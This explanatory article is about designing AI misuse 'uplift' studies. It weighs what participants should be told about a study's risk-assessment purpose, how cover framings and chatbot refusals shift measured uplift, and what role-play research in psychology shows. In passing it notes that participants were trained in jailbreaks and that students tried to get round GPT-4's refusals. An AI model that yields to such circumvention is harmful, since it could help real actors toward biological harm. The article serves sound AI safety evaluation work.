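# What to tell participants in studies of AI misuse risk: disclosing or withholding the risk-assessment purpose

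## What is an AI uplift study, and why is it hard to decide what to tell participants?

An AI uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with only conventional tools such as internet search. The methods come from medicine and the social sciences, and researchers have used them to study AI in programming, legal work, education and customer service. Some uplift studies examine misuse by measuring whether a chatbot would help an untrained person do work that could contribute to serious harm, often work related to biological weapons. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Seven of the 16 studies discussed dealt at least in part with worst-case misuse.

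AI developers and governments use such results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it. Underestimating uplift can lead them to release a dangerous model, and overestimating it can lead them to restrict a useful one. The study's design therefore matters, including what participants are told. Researchers can say that they are measuring whether AI makes a dangerous activity easier. They can also present the work as a preparedness exercise, a fictional scenario or an ordinary research task, or give no reason at all. Their choice bears on participants' right to know what they are joining, and it may also change the performance the study measures.

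### How the experiment works

Researchers recruit a group of people and assign each of them by chance to one of two arms. Participants in the AI arm may use a chatbot as well as the internet. Participants in the internet-only arm get the internet with the chatbots blocked. Everyone attempts the same task, and assessors score the results against a pass mark that the researchers set beforehand. Because chance spreads talent, motivation and prior knowledge over both arms, a gap in success rates that is too large to be luck must come from the AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed this plan with 153 novices, who spent eight weeks on five laboratory tasks. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot.)

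Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They recommend giving the comparison group search engines and documentation, because people without these would do worse than they do in real life and the AI would look more useful than it is. They also recommend a third condition in which the AI attempts the task alone, to show whether the human contributes anything. The tasks are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.

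The usual analysis compares everyone whom the researchers offered the AI with everyone whom they did not, regardless of how much the first group used it. Statisticians call the result the intent-to-treat effect. In the AI arm that Hong and colleagues studied, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Anything that makes participants reluctant to question the chatbot, including what researchers tell them about the study, can therefore lower the measured uplift even though the chatbot is just as capable.

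An invented study will make the arithmetic concrete. A laboratory recruits adults with no laboratory experience, who try to learn some harmless techniques, such as measuring out small volumes accurately and keeping a cell culture alive. Half of them have a chatbot and the internet, half have the internet only. The researchers want to know whether AI lowers the barrier to dangerous biological work, for which a person would need the same techniques, but they withhold this purpose from the participants. In the internet-only arm 20% of the participants reach the pass mark, and in the AI arm 40% do. Take these as the true rates, free of sampling error. They are of the size that a real team might expect: Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% would complete the core sequence of tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. (They found far lower rates.)

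The two common ways to summarise the uplift both compare the success rate in the AI arm (*p₁*) with that in the internet-only arm (*p₀*).

| Summary | Formula | In the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | *D* = *p₁* − *p₀* | 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points |
| Uplift ratio | *U* = *p₁* / *p₀* | 40% / 20% = 2 |

The difference, *D*, is the number of extra people in every hundred who succeed because they had AI. The ratio, *U*, is the factor by which AI multiplies success. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it has no units, so it can be compared across tasks with quite different scoring. But the ratio doesn't show how many more people succeed. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give *U* = 2, although *D* is one percentage point in the first case and 40 in the second.

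When nobody in the internet-only arm succeeds, the denominator is zero and *U* becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has made possible what was impossible before. With arms of realistic size, this can happen by chance. If the true success rate without AI were 2%, an arm of 75 people would have no successes more than one time in five.

A third summary, the odds ratio, is sometimes mistaken for *U*. The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures, so the odds ratio in the invented study is (40/60) / (20/80), or about 2.7, although the uplift ratio is 2. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without, but that figure is an odds ratio. In the paper's adjusted estimates, accuracy rose from about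 5% to a little over 17%, which makes *U* roughly 3.4 and *D* roughly 12 percentage points.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes an improvement, when AI may leave performance unchanged or make it worse. The objection has some force. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the AI arm completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only arm, though with so few successes the difference could easily be due to chance.

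### Knowing the arm and knowing the purpose

A drug trial can keep patients from knowing whether they got the drug by giving some of them a sugar pill. Uplift studies have no equivalent, because participants can tell whether they have a chatbot or are blocked from using one. Zhang and colleagues state that "no placebo for LLM treatment exists", and Hong and colleagues found it infeasible to keep participants from knowing their arm. Hong's team did keep nearly all of the staff from knowing which arm participants were in. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both arms before anyone scored them.

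Researchers have hidden the AI condition from participants in some experiments, but they could do so for reasons that don't apply to uplift studies. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), researchers led participants in a pointing task to believe that an AI was supporting them when it was not. This works because the supposed help acts silently in the background, but nobody can fake a conversation partner that explains laboratory technique. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), a trial of chatbots that tutor students in essay writing, researchers gave both arms a chatbot and did not tell students that the trial was comparing two approaches. An uplift study could copy this by giving the comparison arm a weak chatbot, but it would then measure the gain from a good chatbot over a bad one, rather than the gain over the internet, which is what matters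 for misuse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a placeholder interface for the comparison arm, with the same layout and the AI features switched off. This removes differences in screen design between the arms but does not persuade anyone that they are talking to an AI.

Researchers can withhold part of the study's purpose even though they cannot withhold which arm a participant is in. A novice in the invented study sees cells, instruments and a laptop. These don't show her why the researchers chose these techniques, which are as useful for making vaccines or teaching undergraduates as for causing harm. She can easily guess that the study is about AI, because a chatbot is available on some laptops and blocked on others. But the researchers can avoid telling her that they are studying the risk of misuse.

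### Four levels of disclosure

Researchers writing a consent form can choose among four levels of disclosure. For the invented study, the wording might be as follows.

| Level | What participants would read | How it stands to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Full purpose | "We are measuring whether AI makes it easier for untrained people to do work that could contribute to a biological weapon." | True, with the danger stated |
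| General purpose | "We are studying how people use AI in laboratory work." | True, with the danger left out |
| Silence | "You will attempt several laboratory tasks with the tools on this laptop." | No purpose given |
| False purpose | "We are trying out materials for a new college course." | False, because there is no course |

Purpose disclosure means telling participants the study's full purpose. Incomplete disclosure means telling them only a general purpose, or saying nothing about it, without stating anything false. A cover story is a false purpose given to participants.

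Telling participants only a study's general purpose affects them differently from telling them nothing about its purpose. People want a reason for what they are doing, so participants who aren't given one will supply their own. Their guesses may differ from one person to the next and may include the true purpose. Stating a general purpose gives everyone the same partial belief at the start, though they may not hold it throughout the study.

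The level depends on what the researchers intend as well as on the wording. If the laboratory really planned a college course and meant to use the results for it, the sentence in the bottom row of the table would be true, and the study would be at or near the level of general purpose. A cover framing is any description that gives participants a reason for the task other than measuring misuse risk. Whether it is a cover story also depends on what the researchers intend.

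Researchers can combine authorised concealment with stating a general purpose, stating no purpose or stating a false one. Before the study starts, participants agree that the researchers will withhold or misdescribe some of the purpose until a debriefing at the end. In the debriefing, the researchers explain what they withheld and why. A consent form for the invented study might give the general purpose and add that staff will explain the rest on the last day. Participants then know that something is missing but not what it is, and some of them will start to wonder.

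A level of disclosure holds only if every study document is consistent with it. The name of a funder, the title of an ethics application or a public registration of the study plan can reveal to a curious participant what the consent form leaves out. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes host a secure, access-controlled registry for uplift studies to protect sensitive protocols. Such a registry would also keep participants who search for the study by name from finding its purpose there.

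### Whose uplift?

Withholding a misuse study's purpose might keep volunteers' behaviour natural, but that is not the behaviour researchers want to measure. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, defined by the population, treatment, comparison and outcome. For a misuse study, the population of interest is people who want to cause harm, and no one can recruit them. Paskov and colleagues describe how researchers instead recruit students, professionals or domain experts, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries. The resulting estimates, they write, depend on how well the design, incentives and task framing approximate the behaviour of interest.

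A wrongdoer knows what the work is for and wants it to succeed. Volunteers who have read the study's full purpose know what the work could be used for but, being law-abiding, don't want anyone to succeed at it. Volunteers who haven't read it lack that reason for reluctance and may want very much to do well, for the pay or the satisfaction, but they don't know the goal. Researchers can ask volunteers to pretend to have a wrongdoer's goal and motive, but a pretended motive may not keep anyone at a laboratory bench for eight weeks.

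The task probably determines which of the two features matters more. Following a detailed task sheet takes stamina more than insight into the goal, so concealing the goal may make little difference. But participants who must plan a project from scratch have to decide which questions are worth asking, and not knowing the goal puts them at a real disadvantage.

Random assignment makes the two arms alike, so the comparison between them is fair for people with these participants' beliefs and motives, but it cannot turn the result into an estimate for people with other beliefs and motives. Researchers also cannot assume that the effects of a different state of mind will cancel out when they compare the arms. As long as the arms' success rates differ, *D* and *U* together determine both rates, because *p₀* = *D* / (*U* − 1), so if a wrongdoer's state of mind would change either rate, it would change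 at least one of *D* and *U*. Suppose that wrongdoers working in the invented laboratory would succeed 30% of the time with the internet and 60% with AI. The ratio would still be 2, but the difference would be 30 percentage points instead of 20. If the rates were 30% and 50%, the difference would still be 20 points, but the ratio would fall to about 1.7.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template sentence for reporting a result, with places for the population, task, form of AI access, comparison and study period, but not for what participants believed the study's purpose was. A report of the invented study would need to include that belief: among novices who did not know that the researchers were measuring misuse risk, access to AI raised the success rate from 20% to 40%.

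## What have published studies told their participants?

Published reports of uplift studies describe the tasks, chatbots and scoring at length, but most don't say what the researchers told participants the study was for. They mention informed consent without quoting the consent form. Readers have to infer how much the researchers disclosed from what else participants saw, such as the task sheets, training, confidentiality terms and survey questions. This is easy for studies that set openly dangerous tasks, but often impossible for the laboratory trials, where the tasks are harmless.

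### Dangerous questions on paper

The early studies asked people to plan or to find information, and the danger was evident from the task itself. *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) describes a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training investigated whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The assignment fully disclosed the purpose, because the students were asked to investigate the risk themselves. The exercise had no internet-only arm, so it could not measure uplift.

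In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, a US policy research organisation, had teams play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Some teams had a chatbot and the internet, and others had only the internet. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to how viable the plans were. The role-play was a cover framing, but it hid nothing about the danger from participants.

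OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study of 100 people who worked alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered five written questions, one on each of five stages in creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

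These participants could not have mistaken the subject. The one question that OpenAI published as an example names a dangerous virus and asks for a complete method of producing it. Before they saw any questions, participants passed a criminal background check, signed a non-disclosure agreement and took three kinds of training from Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm that wrote the tasks:

- Training on dual-use research, meaning research that can serve both good and harmful ends, covered the kinds of experiment that US policy singled out for oversight. LLMs were among its examples.
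- Confidentiality training warned that what participants produced could help an adversary carry out an attack, even if every piece of it came from open sources. Participants were not to discuss it, post it or save it.
- Training on LLMs covered how to question a model well, the mistakes that models tend to make, and common "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to answer what it is built to refuse.

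OpenAI does not quote the consent form, so the exact wording of the purpose is unknown. But the study belongs at or near the full-purpose level. Participants were told explicitly about the danger in their confidentiality training. They could infer the comparison with AI almost as easily, because everyone had a lesson in using LLMs, and those in the internet-only arm then learned that using one would disqualify them.

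OpenAI probably could not have concealed the purpose even if it had wanted to. The questions could teach participants something hazardous, so OpenAI kept the sample small and made each of the five questions about a different biological agent, so that no one could combine the answers into a plan for a single weapon. Precautions such as background checks and non-disclosure agreements protect against that hazard, but participants can also tell from them what kind of study they have joined. A team that sets openly dangerous tasks therefore discloses much of its purpose in practice.

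The same probably holds for the trials that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran in 2025 on how novices would go about acquiring a bioweapon. The danger was the subject of the task, whatever the consent forms contained. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in these trials as notable and as one reason Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

### Harmless tasks at the bench

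Hong and colleagues point out that public studies before theirs had mostly given participants written tasks. A real laboratory changes what participants can see, because researchers can't let beginners handle anything dangerous. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) made safety their first criterion for choosing a task. The materials had to be harmless, and no likely mistake should make them hazardous.

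Romero-Severson and colleagues' own study was a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory before. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. All ten tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four in the ChatGPT group had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues give a total of three for the internet-only group, but the successes they describe add up to two. The discrepancy hardly matters with groups this small. Because of the group sizes, and because experts stepped in whenever someone got stuck, the pilot shows that such a study can be run but little about the size of the uplift.

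Both groups got the same task description, with an estimate of about three days of work in phases that each depended on the one before. Participants gave written consent and completed the training the laboratory requires of all its workers. The researchers also encouraged the ChatGPT group to use the model's "deep research" mode. The methods section doesn't include what participants heard about the reason for the task, so the level of disclosure is unclear. Employees of a laboratory that does national security work may also have guessed more about the purpose than members of the public would.

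Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future studies start from an explicit threat model, a short account of an imagined wrongdoer's motives and resources. This is meant to guide the researchers' choice of task and pass mark, and participants need not see it. They also propose adding obstacles such as short deadlines, missing materials or mislabelled samples, because too many people in the internet-only group could complete the task, which leaves little room for AI to help. Mislabelling a sample, unlike setting a short deadline, means telling participants something false, so a study could be open about its purpose and still deceive them about its materials.

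Hong and colleagues report far more about how they dealt with participants. They advertised at universities near Boston, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events, and accepted adults with no more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. The recruitment and consent materials stressed that taking part was voluntary and that anyone who left would keep the pay they had already earned. Participants earned an hourly wage, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions. They all received safety training and four hours of training in using LLMs, which used examples close to biology but not taken from the study.

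The task sheets gave objectives and nothing else. For the cell culture task, for instance, participants had to keep a line of cells alive through three rounds of transfer to fresh containers, with a set share of the cells still living each time. They received no protocol and no definitions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. (Unlike a wrong label, a long inventory tells no lies.)

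Together, the five tasks model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants met them as separate challenges. Hong and colleagues say they separated the tasks so that people could work on several at once. The separation may also have hidden the larger process from novices. The materials did not suggest a dangerous purpose either, because the virus that participants produced does not cause disease and the researchers deliberately chose tasks whose products were biologically unrelated.

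Hong and colleagues do not report what participants were told about the study's purpose. They state that the trial satisfies CONSORT 2025, the standard guidelines for reporting randomised trials, which implies that, in their judgement, a report can meet those guidelines without this information. Nothing in the report suggests a cover story, but it is unclear whether participants were told the full purpose or given only a general statement about AI and laboratory work.

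The researchers could not have hidden that the study involved AI, because all participants took the LLM training before being randomly assigned to an arm. Participants therefore knew from the start roughly what a general statement of purpose would have told them.

The trial's main result was no significant difference between the arms in completing the core sequence. The difference on the cell culture task fell just short of statistical significance, with 68.8% succeeding in the AI arm and 55.3% in the internet-only arm. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest reduction in success to a sizeable increase.

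### Code names

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered many written questions over two months, sometimes with LLMs and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with LLMs or without them. On three of the four question sets that had expert scores, novices with LLMs beat experts who had only the internet.

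Each question set had a code name, and the stated reason was to prevent cheating, since a participant who knew the name of a published test might look up the answers. The code names also hid titles such as "Human Pathogen Capabilities Test", but the questions were still about pathogens and how to work with them. The code names did not fully prevent cheating, as a few participants found questions from two of the published sets online, and the team stopped collecting data on one of those sets early. Hiding the origin of a task is similarly difficult in any uplift study, because participants in both arms need internet access and can paste a question into a search engine.

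Zhang and colleagues told participants in the condition without LLMs that they could use ordinary search with its AI summaries switched off, and encouraged those in the LLM condition to use the models. All participants agreed not to share the questions outside the study. The paper does not say what reason they were given, and a participant could easily have supposed that the aim was to keep a test from leaking. In OpenAI's study, the confidentiality training gave the possibility of an attack as the reason for secrecy.

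They don't report the wording of any consent form either, but they do report some of what they said to participants. After each task, they asked people in the LLM condition to describe the strengths and weaknesses of the models "specifically for these biosecurity tasks". Biosecurity is the protection of people against biological harm, so participants could learn from the word that the subject was danger, but not that they were standing in for people who might cause it.

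The ten participants who switched between conditions would have come across that phrase after their first task with LLMs, with weeks of further work ahead. Most of the 47 did only one task, so the phrase came too late to affect their performance. Some participants may have understood the study's purpose without it, since most of those who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, and the participants included expert "red teamers", people who test AI systems by trying to misuse them. The study's disclosure therefore falls somewhere between general and full purpose, probably at different points for different participants.

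### What participants learned along the way

Survey questions can reveal a study's interests even when the consent form does not. In weeks two and eight, Hong and colleagues asked participants how much LLMs were helping them or, in the internet-only arm, how much LLMs would have helped. Participants without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have been useful, while those with LLMs came to find them less helpful. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attributed the LLM arm's disappointment to the LLMs rather than to the difficulty of the work. Zhang and colleagues likewise asked participants without LLMs which of the day's obstacles an LLM might have helped them overcome.

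Such questions measure what people believe about AI's usefulness, not what they believe about the study's purpose, which neither team reports having asked about.

Participants can also learn about the risk from the chatbot. When a model refuses to answer, the participant learns that its developer considers the question dangerous, and this can only happen in the AI arm. OpenAI gave its experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, but the students had the ordinary version. A rough text search, which also picked up some technical errors, found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Students spent noticeable time trying to get round them. The questions in that study had already made the danger clear, but in a trial with harmless-looking tasks, refusals could leave the two arms with different beliefs about the purpose even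 though everyone had signed the same form. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off, which would have removed at least some of the hints.

How often participants met such obstacles is less clear than one headline figure suggests. Zhang and colleagues state that 89.6% of participants with LLMs reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The figure comes from an LLM that read participants' written comments and marked those that mentioned trouble with safeguards. None of the questions the team printed was about safeguards, so the 89.6% are people who didn't bring the subject up. The same kind of marking found mentions of LLM refusals from 22% of participants in the condition without LLMs, which suggests it was unreliable.

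Participants could also tell, to differing degrees, that someone was watching. OpenAI had the experts work at a secure site, where staff took their phones and a supervisor watched their screens. Zhang and colleagues required participants to hand in their notes and used software to log nearly every question they asked the models. Hong and colleagues recorded activity on the study's laptops with monitoring software but do not report what they told participants about it.

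These studies can't show whether disclosing the purpose affected the results. OpenAI's study, which stated its purpose most plainly, found a small gain, Zhang and colleagues found a large one, and Hong and colleagues found none on their main measure. But OpenAI tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on about three hours of written work, while Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 models over eight weeks of laboratory work, with different participants and a different standard of success. Any of these differences could explain the gap in results. No team reports describing the purpose differently to different participants, so comparisons within each study can't isolate the effect of disclosure either.

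| Study | Stated purpose | Task wording | Level of disclosure | Unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not quoted; training warned that the material could aid an attack | Openly hazardous written questions | Full purpose, or very close to it | Text of the consent form |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Not given in the methods section | A harmless three-day laboratory procedure, described identically to both groups | Cannot be settled from the methods section | The methods section omits the reason participants heard for the task |
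| Hong and colleagues | Not reported; LLM training made the interest in AI plain | Bare objectives for five separate laboratory challenges | At least general purpose in effect | Whether participants knew that the trial concerned misuse |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not reported; a survey question mentioned "biosecurity tasks" | Biology questions under code names | Between general and full purpose | Text of the consent form; the reason given for confidentiality |

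## How does each cover framing change the task people perform?

Participants decide what a good result would be partly from what they think the task is for, so two studies that use the same task sheet can measure different things. Suppose the invented laboratory asks every novice to keep a culture of harmless cells alive for two weeks and write a one-page procedure that another beginner could follow. The researchers could introduce this assignment in four ways.

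| Framing | Opening of the instructions | When the opening is true |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness exercise | "A health agency wants to know how fast newcomers could learn to help laboratories in an outbreak." | If an agency wants this information and will use the results |
| Fictional scenario | "Imagine that you belong to a group that means to cause harm and has no trained biologist." | Openly make-believe, so it makes no claim to be true |
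| Research assistance | "Our laboratory needs healthy cells, and a clear procedure for next year's students." | If the laboratory will use the cells and the procedure |
| Stated purpose | "We are measuring whether AI makes it easier for untrained people to do work that could contribute to a biological weapon." | True of the invented study as it stands |

The cells either live or die under all four framings, so the framing can affect that half of the assignment only by changing how hard people try. It can affect the written procedure more, because that half has no natural standard of success and participants have to imagine one.

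### What counts as a good answer

A novice who reads the preparedness opening believes she is helping to protect people. She aims for a procedure that is safe and easy to teach, so she spends part of her page on gloves, spills and waste, looks for official training material and asks the chatbot which mistakes beginners make. Assessors who score only whether the cells would survive give her no credit for the safety advice. An open-ended planning task would widen the gap between what she does and what the researchers want to measure, because someone who thinks she is preparing for an attack will research how to detect and contain one, while the researchers want to know how far she would get in carrying it out. She may not see through the framing, but the word "outbreak" has already made her think of disease, and she may wonder why an agency in a hurry would keep half its trainees from using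 a chatbot. Researchers can fairly easily make the description partly true, because measuring a danger is one way of preparing for it.

A participant who reads the research-assistance opening thinks of herself as a junior member of staff. She assumes a good procedure is the one laboratories already use, so she looks up a standard version, asks the chatbot routine questions and stops when the result would satisfy a supervisor. The task fits this description well, but the study's arrangements do not, because a laboratory that needed healthy cells would be unlikely to give the work to beginners without a protocol and then block the chatbot for half of the group. If the laboratory has no use for the cells, a participant who notices the mismatch has caught the researchers in a falsehood, and she may start to doubt the rest of the instructions.

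Telling participants the real purpose leaves no cover story for them to see through, though some may doubt that growing harmless cells reveals much about weapons. They still don't know what the researchers would consider a good result. One participant may think that only her best work gives an accurate measurement, while another may think that doing poorly with the chatbot would be good news for everyone. Both know the researchers' goal, but neither has a wrongdoer's goal. Knowing the purpose could still direct their searches on an open-ended task, because they would know to look for whatever would stop a beginner.

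The fictional scenario gives participants the wrongdoer's goal, so they can judge which steps matter to the imagined group and leave out the safety advice. But participants may judge their answers as fiction and write what a ruthless character would write, with more drama than working detail, particularly if they think the assessors want a convincing performance. The scenario also reveals most of the study's purpose, since most people would soon guess why researchers had asked them to imagine such a group.

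When participants pursue the wrong goal, success rates fall even though the participants are no less skilled, and the drop may not be equal in the two arms. A chatbot helps people pursue the goal they describe, so it could lead participants in the AI arm further from the intended task than a search engine would lead those in the internet-only arm.

### How the framing reaches the chatbot

Participants tend to describe a task to a chatbot in the words they were given, and some will paste in the instructions. A model with safeguards responds to those words as well as to the technical question, so a stated purpose can lead it to refuse a harmless task. For example, it may fully answer a question about feeding cells when the prompt mentions next year's students, but refuse the same question when the prompt mentions weapons.

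If these refusals lower the AI arm's success rate from 40% to 30%, and the internet-only arm stays at 20% because it has no model to refuse it, the difference between the arms halves from 20 points to 10 and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. A reader comparing this result with one from a benignly framed study might conclude that disclosure made people try less hard or, if the studies used different models, that one model was safer. OpenAI counted refusals in its students' conversations, which shows that the effect can occur in practice, but it used one framing throughout and could not measure how much the wording contributed.

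Switching the safeguards off, as Hong and colleagues did, largely removes the problem and shows how much the model's knowledge helps a novice, but not how much the public product would help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that people in the AI arm work with the interface and patterns of interaction of a real deployment, which for most commercial models means leaving the safeguards on. The estimate then applies to one model, one set of safeguards and one way of describing the work. A wrongdoer can choose how to describe the work, whereas participants mostly take their description from the researchers. Participants given a benign framing may therefore experience the chatbot more as a careful wrongdoer would, while those told the purpose may experience it more as a careless one would.

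Even when the chatbot answers, the framing may change what it writes. It may respond to the preparedness opening with a simplified lesson and warnings, and to the fictional scenario with something that reads well in a story but has never worked in a lab. Counting refusals would miss both effects. A team could test for them without participants by asking the model the same technical question under each framing and having experts score the answers.

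### Role-play as an honest alternative

Of the four framings, only the fictional scenario can give participants a wrongdoer's goal without telling them anything false. It relies on people behaving in a pretend situation as they would in a real one, an assumption psychologists have debated since the 1960s.

The argument began with objections to deception. In the best-known case, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had participants teach word pairs to another volunteer and punish each mistake with a stronger electric shock. The shocks were fake and the other volunteer was an actor, but 65% of the participants obeyed the experimenter all the way to 450 volts. Kelman (1967), in *Human use of human subjects*, questioned the growing use of deception and proposed role-play as a promising substitute, as Geller (1975), in *A Role-Playing Simulation of Obedience*, recounts. (Geller's study is a doctoral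 dissertation that Milgram supervised.)

Researchers tested the proposal by repeating known experiments with participants who had been told about the deception. In prebriefing, they explained every trick beforehand and asked participants to act as if they knew nothing. In forewarning, which comes close to authorised concealment, they warned participants only that some of what they heard might be untrue. A later review, *Lying in the Laboratory* (1982), describes the evidence on prebriefing as mixed, but reports that every known test of forewarning had produced the same results as deception. The forewarning results support role-play less than they seem to, because forewarned participants still don't know which parts are false and so have much less to pretend.

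Results vary considerably for participants who knew everything. In 1967 Greenberg tried to reproduce a well-known finding about anxiety and the wish for company by asking students at their classroom desks to pretend that an experiment was about to begin. Trying to make some of them more anxious than others did not affect their answers, and the expected pattern appeared only when he grouped them by the anxiety they reported. In 1970 Willis and Willis found that role-players, like deceived participants, conformed more to people who seemed competent, but they did not reproduce a subtler effect of the instructions. Wahl reproduced that effect two years later. In 1974 Holmes and Bennett found that role-players could report the right amount of anxiety, although their bodies didn't show it.

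Role-play most strikingly matched the results of deception in a repeat of Milgram's obedience study. O'Leary and colleagues told undergraduates that the shocks were fake and that their own behaviour was under study, and 70% still went to 450 volts. Geller regards this as the best evidence for role-play. The result also counts against the idea that role-players just act out a guess about how people would behave, because the students and psychiatrists Milgram asked to predict his results got them wrong.

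Freedman objected in 1969 that role-play was mostly a return to a prescientific age in which intuition and consensus stood in for data. He argued that people who enact what they think others would do can reproduce only what everybody already expects, while experiments are most useful when they contradict expectations. Geller replies that Freedman was criticizing exercises in which people imagine a situation, since Freedman said he knew of no study that had fully staged one for informed participants. In a 1972 review, Miller called the prospects for role-play very poor and warned that two methods can give the same result for different reasons. *Lying in the Laboratory* lists Cooper (1976) among those who defended deception because it gives a laboratory situation more impact. Movahedi (1977) wrote in *Role Playing* that the exchange in which Cooper took part had clarified little.

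Miller's warning applies to the obedience results. Geller reasons that a participant who is absorbed in the scene may obey because it is hard to defy the experimenter, while one who is not absorbed may obey because he knows that nobody is getting hurt. Both press the last switch, so the percentages don't distinguish them. To tell them apart, Geller included a version in which the experimenter leaves the room. He expected the absorbed participants to stop obeying, as Milgram's participants had, and the others to carry on. Movahedi raises a similar difficulty about a role-play by Mixon, in which six of ten men went to the highest shock on a paper drawing of the machine. The men may have been obeying Mixon or playing the part of an actor. Movahedi objects more generally that the rules for playing a role may differ from the rules for being in it.

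People also don't always act out what they think others would do. Sakai (2012), in *Effectiveness of a Typical-Person Heuristic for the Prediction of Conformity Behavior*, used a classic test in which a group of actors agree on an obviously wrong answer about the length of some lines. In the real experiment, participants had gone along with the group on 38.2% of the critical trials. Sakai showed a video of it, filmed from a participant's viewpoint, to students who knew about the trick. Those who answered as if they were participants conformed on 12.7% of the trials. Those who predicted what a typical student at their university would do gave the conforming answer on 38.2%, the same as in the real experiment. Sakai suggests that the role-players didn't want to look like conformists. They also wrote their answers privately, with no group to hear them, which made this a hard test for role-play.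 But the result does suggest that people can know how others behave and still portray themselves as behaving better.

A volunteer who plays a wrongdoer could err in the same direction, by making the character more hesitant or scrupulous than a real wrongdoer would be. Asking volunteers to predict what a typical wrongdoer would do would not solve the problem, because an uplift study needs people to do the work, and few volunteers know any wrongdoers. Predictions also depend heavily on how the situation is described. When Mixon read people partial accounts of the obedience experiment and asked them how it would continue, predicted obedience ranged from zero to 90%, depending on the account.

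Still, most of these experiments measured choices or feelings, whereas an uplift study measures ability. Role-play should distort laboratory results less than results on obedience, because a volunteer can't fake living cells the way she can fake obedience. Any distortion should come mainly from changes in how long people persist. A fictional scenario is riskier when the study assesses written plans, because someone playing a role can more easily appear competent on paper.

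Participants may also doubt researchers who tell them that something is pretence. Geller had a staff member who never played a part explain the role-play to 90 men, and the sample shocks they received produced no sensation. Even so, before the session began, 5.5% thought or were convinced that the shocks were real, and 7.7% were unsure. The proportion who were firmly convinced that the shocks were fake fell from 73.3% to 55.6% during the session, when they could hear the screams. A novice who is told to imagine a weapons group, and then finds real cells on her bench, may similarly doubt that they are harmless.

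### Planning imagined wrongs

Psychologists who study malevolent creativity, the use of original ideas to harm others on purpose, routinely ask volunteers to plan wrongdoing. *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry* describes a task with four everyday injustices, such as a neighbour who promises to pay for help with a renovation and later denies it. Participants think of as many original ways to get back at the offender as they can. The researchers chose situations that would make people at least moderately angry, so participants don't have to invent a motive.

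A cover framing can also give the motive to someone other than the participant. *The inhibitory effect of moral emotions on malevolent creativity* describes a version in which participants have five minutes to help a man called Ming secretly take revenge on somebody who broke his computer. Four raters judge the ideas, which are scored on number, originality and harmfulness, but not on whether the revenge would work. This scoring suits research on creativity, but in an uplift study it would reward the dramatic answers that a fictional scenario already encourages.

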